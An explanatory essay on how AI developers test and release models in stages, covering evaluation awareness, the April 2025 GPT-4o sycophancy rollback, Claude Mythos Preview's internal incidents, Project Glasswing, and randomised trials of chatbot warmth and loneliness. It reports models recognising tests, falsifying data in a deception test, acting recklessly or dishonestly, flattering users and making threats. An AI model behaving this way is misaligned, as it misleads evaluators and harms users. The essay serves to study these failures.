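Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased in some cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test much more often than its predecessors, but this had only modest effects on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study with a similar result, but it also cites an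 outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Good test results are hard to interpret when a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

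Tests can also overstate a model's danger. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside software projects in simulated hacking exercises, and its reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that no one can get hurt, the exercises overstate the danger. The problem is growing with newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

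### Conversations that are too short

Deployment simulation replaces one reply in an old conversation but keeps the user's earlier messages, which the user wrote in response to the old model. Suppose someone mentions an odd suspicion about a neighbour, the old model gently questions it, and the user drops the subject. A new model that encouraged such suspicions might have led the same person to write about the neighbour every night for a month. The simulation includes none of those later messages because the user never wrote them.

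In early experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns of conversation did not meaningfully improve its forecasts of how often a model's replies break certain rules. Those forecasts did not cover effects on users, so the result does not show that long conversations have little effect on them.

Emotional reliance is the category closest to such an effect. It covers replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce 10.6 of these per 100,000 replies, slightly fewer than the previous model, but the actual rate was 32.1. The data do not show whether longer simulations would have made the forecast more accurate. Even a perfect forecast would have given the rate of such replies rather than the number of people who became dependent, because the graders labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

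Counting harmful replies can hide large differences in how they affect people. For example, two models might each produce ten replies encouraging dependence in every 100,000. They would get the same score even if the first model's ten replies went to ten different people who were unaffected, and the second's all went to one lonely person over a month. OpenAI removes account details before replaying conversations, which protects privacy but also prevents the researchers from following one person across conversations.

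A person can also become dependent on a chatbot even if a grader would flag none of its replies. Patient, friendly answers may each be harmless but still replace conversations with friends if someone spends four hours a day on them.

Public data are even less suited to finding such effects. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used had at most two user messages. They call for public datasets that cover several sessions, which would show how people's writing changes over time, but not how they sleep or whether they still see their friends.

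Developers could have an AI model play the user for weeks of simulated conversation. This would show how the tested model behaves late in a long exchange, but it couldn't measure harms such as lost sleep or neglected friendships, because the user, like the targets in Anthropic's influence campaign test, would be simulated.

### Which harms need people

If a grader can recognise a harm in a model's words or actions, developers can look for it without exposing anyone, and they have little reason to wait for a cohort of users to encounter it. Graders can recognise instructions for making a weapon, invented facts and deleted files. They can also recognise the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, if someone has told them to look for it.

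Pre-release tests can still miss very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations would probably contain no case of a failure that happens once in 10 million. Running more simulations helps, and so do red teaming and forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues when developers know what to look for. But a failure nobody has thought of may first appear after release.

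Replay also requires conversations from earlier users. A company with a new kind of product has none, and old conversations contain no requests for abilities that earlier models lacked. A small first release can supply the missing conversations. Its users still face some risk, but the company can use their conversations to test later versions before anyone else tries them.

Dependence, delusions, loneliness and loss of skills are harms to a person, and the same reply can help one user and hurt another. Many of these harms are also likely to be delayed or cumulative. To find them, researchers have to follow users for weeks or months and compare them with similar people who did not use the model.

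## How AI developers release in stages, and what the GPT-4o test missed

AI developers expose people to new models in stages, but they learn from each stage only what they measure. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of ChatGPT users before releasing it to everyone. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The test users encountered this fault, but their ratings and usage patterns made the update look like an improvement. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of its general release.

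Staged releases take five main forms, and a developer may use several for one model.

| Form | Who uses the model | How long | What the developer checks | What makes it pull back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview | The model's actions, through automated monitoring and staff reports | Serious incidents, which lead to retraining |
| Invited testers | Outside safety researchers and red teams | Three days in one test of GPT-6 Astra | Whether testers can provoke harmful behaviour | A failure that the developer considers serious |
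| Partners only | Selected organisations | Weeks to months | Partners' feedback and the strength of safeguards | Weak safeguards, which delay wider access |
| A/B test | A small random share of users | Unpublished for GPT-4o | Ratings, preferences and usage, and sometimes harmful replies | Worse results than the current version |
| Gradual widening | More people at each step | A day for the GPT-4o update, a few weeks for Gemini 4 Carbon | Complaints and real conversations | Harmful behaviour, which leads to new restrictions or a return to the old version |

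The last column mostly describes judgements that developers make case by case. Merck, by contrast, fixed in advance how many cases would justify stopping its rotavirus trial.

### What staff and invited testers have caught

Internal use has revealed serious problems that a shorter check missed. Early in 2026, Anthropic saw signs during training that Claude Mythos Preview would be far more capable than its earlier models. The company delayed wide staff use for 24 hours while a small group tested the model, a step it had never taken before. The group ran about a dozen checks in parallel, such as trying to get the model to steal the company's cryptographic keys and replaying a week of coding requests from staff. They found no evidence that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and Anthropic opened it to staff on 24 February.

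By the time Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, internal use had produced a few dozen significant incidents, in which the model typically acted recklessly to finish a task. The most worrying behaviours had not appeared in the 24-hour check. Anthropic says this was partly because they were rare and tended to arise during long tasks, which its automated tester could not imitate well. It also says that a small group of testers could not match the variety of the whole staff's work, and that the one-day limit encouraged them to look for blatant failures.

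Some of these behaviours were too rare for any small group to find. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest conduct in fewer than 1 in 500,000 responses. Testers would need to review at least 1.5 million responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response, and nearly all the incidents involved earlier versions. Outside partners in a small pilot reported nothing serious. This is weak evidence that the retraining worked, because a pilot that small could easily miss behaviour this rare.

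Invited testers look for harm deliberately. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* asks outside safety researchers to apply for access to its next models, in addition to the red teams and testing organisations it already uses. Some testers have also noticed effects on themselves. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that these testers thanked the chatbot more often than before, and that when testing ended, some told it they would miss it. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The voice feature prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional wellbeing.

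OpenAI then opened the voice feature to a small group of users. A spokesperson told Tom's Guide that the company would expand access based on what it learned and the exact timing depended on its standards for safety and reliability (*OpenAI to make GPT-4o Advanced Voice available*).

### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

Staged release originally meant publishing smaller models before larger ones. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can download to run the model. According to OpenAI's timetable, quoted in *Staged release* by the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman, the company published a model with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

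Anyone could use even the first version, so the stages limited the model's capability rather than the number of people who had it. If a problem appeared, OpenAI could withhold the next size, but it could not take back weights that people had already downloaded. The stages also gave researchers time to prepare. In May, OpenAI published text samples from all four sizes so people could learn to detect machine-written text and study the models' biases before the largest one came out.

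OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now run their most capable models on their own computers, so they can choose who uses a model and later cut off access. Stein-Perlman notes that the term "staged release" has become vaguer as a result. It can mean releasing a weaker version first, admitting fewer users, or switching off some functions.

In 2026, Anthropic announced that it would release Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares this with the delay of GPT-2. OpenAI held back GPT-2 as a general precaution because it did not know what effects a text generator might have, whereas Anthropic knew that its model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system.

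Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on the first weeks of this programme. By 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws that they rated as serious. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious in these projects. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious.

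Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the open-source projects, and they had fixed 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Six weeks of restricted access had therefore not given defenders enough time to finish the repairs.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. The company said a general release would have to wait for safeguards against misuse that it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

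The flaws that Glasswing's partners found were in other people's software. The stage protected people who would never use the model, but Anthropic learned comparatively little from it about how the model itself might go wrong. *Proposal*, an online post about Glasswing, suggests turning such programmes into a standard test, in which a fixed group of organisations would publish regular reports on whether each new model was safe to release. One commenter objected that Anthropic had chosen its partners to use abilities it already knew the model had, and had little intention of having them evaluate it. The commenter also worried that early access would give more power to organisations that are already powerful.

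Google also released Gemini 4 Carbon in stages, starting with selected cybersecurity companies in late October 2026. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* reports that Google was still evaluating safeguards and gathering feedback from these first users. Google DeepMind also describes the Fairwind Program, through which Google gives governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies early access to models that can find software flaws. In November, Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses and subscribers who pay $100 a month. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* reports that the first users had quickly found previously unknown software flaws, but it doesn't mention them finding any faults in Carbon itself.

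Restricted releases can also leave out the people most likely to be harmed. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* explains that only selected organisations could use these models at first, through a coding tool or their own software. The models were not available in ChatGPT, and individuals could not apply for access. The organisations sent feedback through their account representatives. Such a preview might reveal that a model deletes files or writes faulty code, but it is unlikely to show how talking to the model every night affects a lonely person.

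After everyone has access to a model, a developer can also widen what it may do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that at general release, the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI knew the new safeguards would also block some legitimate work, and planned to adjust them as it learned from real use.

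### The GPT-4o update

To train an update, OpenAI has the model answer prompts, scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from several reward signals for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data.

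Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded in its 2 May account that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs signal probably contributed because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared these in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

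The automated tests also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that malicious users might do. The company also checked answers about suicide and health. It was researching emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process.

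The people who tried the model by hand were less happy with it. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to continue conversations and to praise users, and set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

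OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because of a few testers' impressions, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

Complaints started almost immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a café that would serve soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy quickly. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

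### Approval rose with the fault

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. A sycophantic model therefore scores well on a test that measures approval. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up data to train the update, so the A/B test partly measured whether the model had learned to win approval, which it had.

A larger cohort would not have fixed this, and would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. For example, flattery might lead users to prefer the new version in 52% of comparisons. If users had no real preference, a lead that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time in 1,000 comparisons, so a cautious company might not trust it. In 10,000 comparisons, it would occur by chance only about once in 30,000 tests.

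A small cohort would probably have been enough if someone had graded the replies for sycophancy. If 10% of the old version's replies and 15% of the new version's were sycophantic, OpenAI would need to grade about 700 replies from each version, one per user, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These rates are invented, but sycophancy was common enough for users to notice it within two days.

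The fialuridine trial also relied on an ambiguous measure of harm, since its doctors could interpret a rise in liver enzymes as a sign that the drug was working.

It is harder to judge whether a longer A/B test would have helped. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If flattery pleases people at first and annoys them later, ratings might have fallen after a few weeks. But someone who becomes dependent on a flattering chatbot may keep rating it highly and use it more each week, so this person would count as a success in a longer test of ratings and daily use.

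OpenAI has not published the size or length of the test, so outsiders cannot rule out that it was also too small or too short. It is also unclear why the test users seemed content when many others complained within days. The general release reached far more people, including some with large social media audiences. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also announced on X that the update improved the model's personality, which may have drawn attention to it. Alternatively, a minority of test users may have disliked the flattery just as much, but their reactions may have been hidden by an average that favoured the update.

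What OpenAI should fix depends on which account of the expert testing is right. If nobody identified sycophancy before launch, OpenAI mainly lacked a way to detect it, and a new sycophancy test would help. If a team did identify it, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers, and would also need a rule that a bad result can stop a popular release.

### The version OpenAI went back to

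An A/B test can miss a fault that the old and new versions share. GG, the late-March version that replaced HH, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI returned to GG anyway because it wanted to keep recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GG had been in general use for about a month by then. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had already received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were monitoring ChatGPT for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

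Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases do not show how many crises ChatGPT caused or which version was responsible, but they cast doubt on whether the April rollback was a complete success. OpenAI removed an obviously flattering version within days, but kept a less obviously flattering one in use until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

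### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also promised to test for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would release some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback. It would also announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI had said little about the April update because it expected the change to be subtle.

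OpenAI's clearest progress is in what it measures. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score (lower is better) of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of prompts, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. OpenAI also measured sycophancy directly in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. It was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B tests still covered only a limited share of users, but OpenAI could now count the results against a model that flattered them.

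OpenAI compared GPT-5 with a version of GPT-4o that was probably still sycophantic, which made a large improvement easier to achieve. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to get a low sycophancy score. If it used a similar score in the A/B test, some of the improvement may have come from GPT-5 learning to produce answers the grader scored well, much as the April update had learned to produce answers that got thumbs-ups.

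Outside evidence suggests the improvement was real. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a study by researchers in New York and London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The research group Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

In October 2025, OpenAI also introduced tests for emotional reliance and other mental health concerns. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that an update released that month produced 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. These tests assess the model's replies but don't measure how those replies affect users.

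There is less evidence about the promised trials with volunteers. GPT-5.6 had an earlier "alpha" stage, but OpenAI directs former participants to the account representatives who work with organisations, so the stage does not seem to have been open to ordinary ChatGPT users who wanted to volunteer.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI would now hold back a popular model that encouraged unhealthy behaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company forecast that replies with prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, while unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It judged that the rise met its safety standard. This judgement may well have been reasonable, but it shows that a worse result does not automatically stop a release.

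Commercial pressure also remains. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Daily use had been one of the measures that favoured HH.

### Bing Chat and visible faults

A limited preview can work when the fault is obvious. In February 2023, Microsoft released a limited preview of Bing Chat, a search engine chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. In long conversations, it made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, so Microsoft limited how long conversations could be.

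A few early users could discover Bing Chat's threatening replies without months of use, because the replies appeared when a conversation ran longer than the usual exchange about a search result. Users could publish these replies, and few people would mistake a threat for good service. Each of GPT-4o's compliments, however, could seem like good service, and thumbs-up ratings recorded it as such.

Limiting conversation length was a sensible response to a fault that appeared late in a conversation, but it would do little about a harm that builds up over many short ones. Microsoft also found the problem during a public preview, after people outside the company had received the threats. If testers had held equally long conversations beforehand, Microsoft might have found it without exposing anyone else.

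### Does staging add much to good safeguards?

Stein-Perlman doubts that staged release adds much protection against deliberate misuse of models that companies run on their own computers, if the company does everything else well. If the company reliably finds a model's dangerous abilities before release, leaves a margin for error, resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and monitors use, a small first group of users would reveal little more. Most new models are also only slightly more capable than those already available, so introducing them gradually achieves little.

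But Stein-Perlman did not think any company met all these conditions, and expected staging to become more important as models approached dangerous levels of ability. Stein-Perlman tentatively recommended that companies first release new models without fine-tuning (further training by customers) or powerful scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks). Companies could also give fuller access to a group small enough to monitor closely.

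One commenter largely agreed that staging is unnecessary when a model can do little more than its predecessors and has no weaknesses that somewhat broader testing would find. The commenter defended limiting scaffolding while a company checks for problems, because access through the company's own interface, with usage limits and monitoring, can prevent some risky uses. They also argued that developers who publish weights need staging more. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but not one that people have downloaded, so it should find any problems before publishing.

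Claude Mythos Preview fits the conditions under which Stein-Perlman expected staging to matter. It was much better at hacking than earlier models, and Anthropic admitted that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release the model generally. Limiting access gave defenders time to find security flaws. Better testing alone could not have done this, because defenders needed the model itself to find them.

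The GPT-4o update was minor and brought no dangerous new ability, so concern about misuse would have given little reason to stage it. After the rollback, OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. Yet staging did not prevent the failure, and a sycophancy test could probably have found the fault without exposing any users. Stein-Perlman is right that better testing could find many of the faults in a model's replies that a small first group of users would reveal, but it could not do the same for dependence or worsening mental health.

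## Trials of harms that build up over weeks of use

Researchers have begun to look for dependence and loneliness among AI users much as drug researchers look for slow side effects. They recruit several hundred or a few thousand people, randomly give them different versions of a chatbot or take AI away from some of them, and survey everyone for weeks. These trials have found small average changes in how people feel about AI and about each other, some of which appeared only after repeated use, and little change in overall wellbeing.

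A modest cohort can be enough to study loneliness, because everyone is lonely to some degree and so every participant's answers add information. In a trial of a rare injury, the information comes mostly from the few people who suffer it. Researchers usually express differences between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 15.7/d² people per group. That is 392 people per group for a difference of 0.2 and 1,570 for a difference of 0.1. Researchers can use fewer people if they also measure them beforehand and several times during the trial.

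A drug trial can vary the strength of a pill, how many pills people take each day and how many weeks they take them. The rough equivalents for a chatbot are how strongly the model behaves in a certain way, how long someone talks to it each day and for how many weeks. Researchers can set the strength of the behavior and the number of weeks, but they have mostly let participants decide how long to talk each day, which makes the effects of heavy use hard to establish.

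### A chatbot with five levels of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and took a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 because they needed to change the model's internal workings, and anyone can download its weights. The model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, and used them to train a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers. Adding the vector at one of the middle layers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant replies more likely.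 They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to get five levels of warmth, with 0 leaving the model's usual behavior unchanged.

The researchers steered the model with a vector instead of instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can talk a model out of such instructions. In simulations where users asked for a different manner, the scores of instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while those of steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived more warmth at each higher setting and found the replies about equally coherent. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

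The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults who matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person talked to one randomly chosen version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and the other half debated British politics. Half had a version with memory of earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

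After the first session, participants rated the warm versions (the two positive settings) 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as engagement ratings gradually fell for the warm versions and rose for the distant ones. Overall, participants found the two kinds about equally helpful.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. Over the four weeks, it averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose in every group, by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. But most of the rise came in the final week, so it may have been a reaction to losing daily access as much as a steady build-up.

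Sadness at an ending is not always a sign of harm, since people also miss good friends. Kirk and colleagues were concerned because other signs of a good relationship did not grow along with the sadness. Participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, and this decline was faster with the warm versions. About 23% of all participants liked their chatbot less over time but became sadder to leave it, which the researchers consider a possible early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a distant one, one more person would show this pattern. That person would not necessarily be dependent, because the researchers counted even slight changes in ratings and did not diagnose anyone.

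At the end of the trial, participants learned that the researchers were shutting down the servers. They could spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate study with a single session. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

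### More warmth did not always mean more attachment

Engagement and attachment both peaked at the moderately warm setting, 0.5, and were lower at the warmest. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when a machine is too emotional or claims experiences it cannot have had.

This complicates safety testing. Drug researchers usually expect more harm at higher doses. A chatbot developer who assumed the same, tested only an extremely warm version and found little attachment could wrongly conclude that milder versions were safer still. The milder settings are also closer to what people use. The researchers had an AI grader score the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot at a setting of 0.28.

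### No benefit to wellbeing

Participants also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between the warm and distant versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% range −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The trial was large enough to make a sizeable average benefit or harm from warmth unlikely.

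This result compares two kinds of chatbot, so it does not show how either compares with having no chatbot. The single-session study comes closest to that comparison. People who discussed emotional topics for a month had about the same emotional health as those who had one session, while people who debated politics did slightly better. Within the main trial, which did assign topics at random, the emotional group ended 0.06 standard deviations below the politics group. Kirk and colleagues think the emotional conversations may have taken time from something more beneficial without doing direct harm.

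### Why a one-day test would favour the warm version

The table compares the warm versions with the distant ones after one session and after four weeks. The one-session results for companionship, beliefs and health come from the separate study, whose participants answered questions about them a month after the session.

| Measure | After one session | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the chatbot | 11 points higher | 4 points higher |
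| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | Not applicable | 6 points higher on average over the trial |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | No clear difference | 6 points higher |
| Belief that AI systems are conscious | No clear difference | 5 points higher |
| Emotional and social health | No clear difference | No clear difference |

After one day, a company would have seen a clearly more engaging chatbot and no sign of harm. The warm versions also left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this effect faded over the month. By week four, the company would have seen a much smaller advantage, more attachment to the chatbot, and no improvement in health to justify that attachment.

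To detect the harm, a company would have needed to ask about attachment as well as run a longer test. The warm versions were still slightly more engaging in week four, so a company that measured only engagement would still have chosen them. The gap was closing by about 0.36 points per session, and at that pace it would have taken another 11 sessions to disappear. OpenAI similarly needed to measure sycophancy to see what was wrong with its GPT-4o update.

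*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict between first impressions and later effects. The researchers let 500 people briefly try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would like to keep talking to, 55% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

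In a separate trial, the same researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The two groups did not differ in mood or in how much time they spent with other people. People with the sycophantic chatbot became almost as willing to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

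A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They had also chosen dilemmas in which agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use. But a brief choice between three chatbots could not have measured satisfaction with friends.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab report a four-week trial of 981 people. They asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

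The most widely quoted result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less, and depended more on the chatbot by the end of the trial. However, participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned an amount of use. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who lost a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more. The correlation does not show that heavy use causes loneliness, but it is a good reason to run a trial that assigns different amounts of use.

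The random assignments had smaller and more mixed effects. At equal amounts of daily use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who could choose their topics freely.

Even these results are not purely randomised comparisons, because the researchers adjusted for daily use, which the assignments had affected. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day on either one therefore matches typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which can make the voice look better than it is. The finding that the benefits of voice disappeared among heavy users has the same weakness.

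Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all groups over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and nobody averaged more than 28, so the trial included hardly anyone who spends hours a night with a chatbot.

### Taking AI away

Comparison groups of people who do not use AI are becoming harder to find. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and asked them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had sent messages to ChatGPT.

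The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. Its members also met more people in person and felt more supported. Among the 442 participants who answered another survey two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Neither survey showed a significant difference in emotional state or general wellbeing.

About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done, not for company. Some said that during the trial they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. If AI use does make people lonelier by replacing such conversations, no test of the model's replies would reveal it, because the harm doesn't come from anything wrong in the replies.

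Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but how many minutes a day they used it made no difference. The first result fits a harm that builds up over months, though long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways. The second fits poorly with the idea that heavy daily use made people lonely in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

The effect needs replication. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found, and relied on repeated surveys to detect a smaller one. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and those who had may have expected to feel more sociable. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, compared with less than $6 for the one-day group. Perhaps for that reason, only 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared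 with 26% of the one-day group. The result was similar when the researchers adjusted for the uneven dropout, but they could only adjust using what they knew about the people who left.

### Null results and a longer study

Some trials have found no harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that every companion chatbot is addictive. But with about 90 people per group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those in the larger trials.

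Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for much longer than any of these trials. They surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still using chatbots intensively, or confiding in them, tended to have lower wellbeing and to spend less time with others in person. The researchers acknowledge that other studies have found that companions reduce loneliness.

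The study had no random assignment, and the researchers measured later chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing in the same survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots replaced friends or people who had lost touch with friends turned to chatbots. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, after the researchers adjusted for earlier wellbeing and later use.

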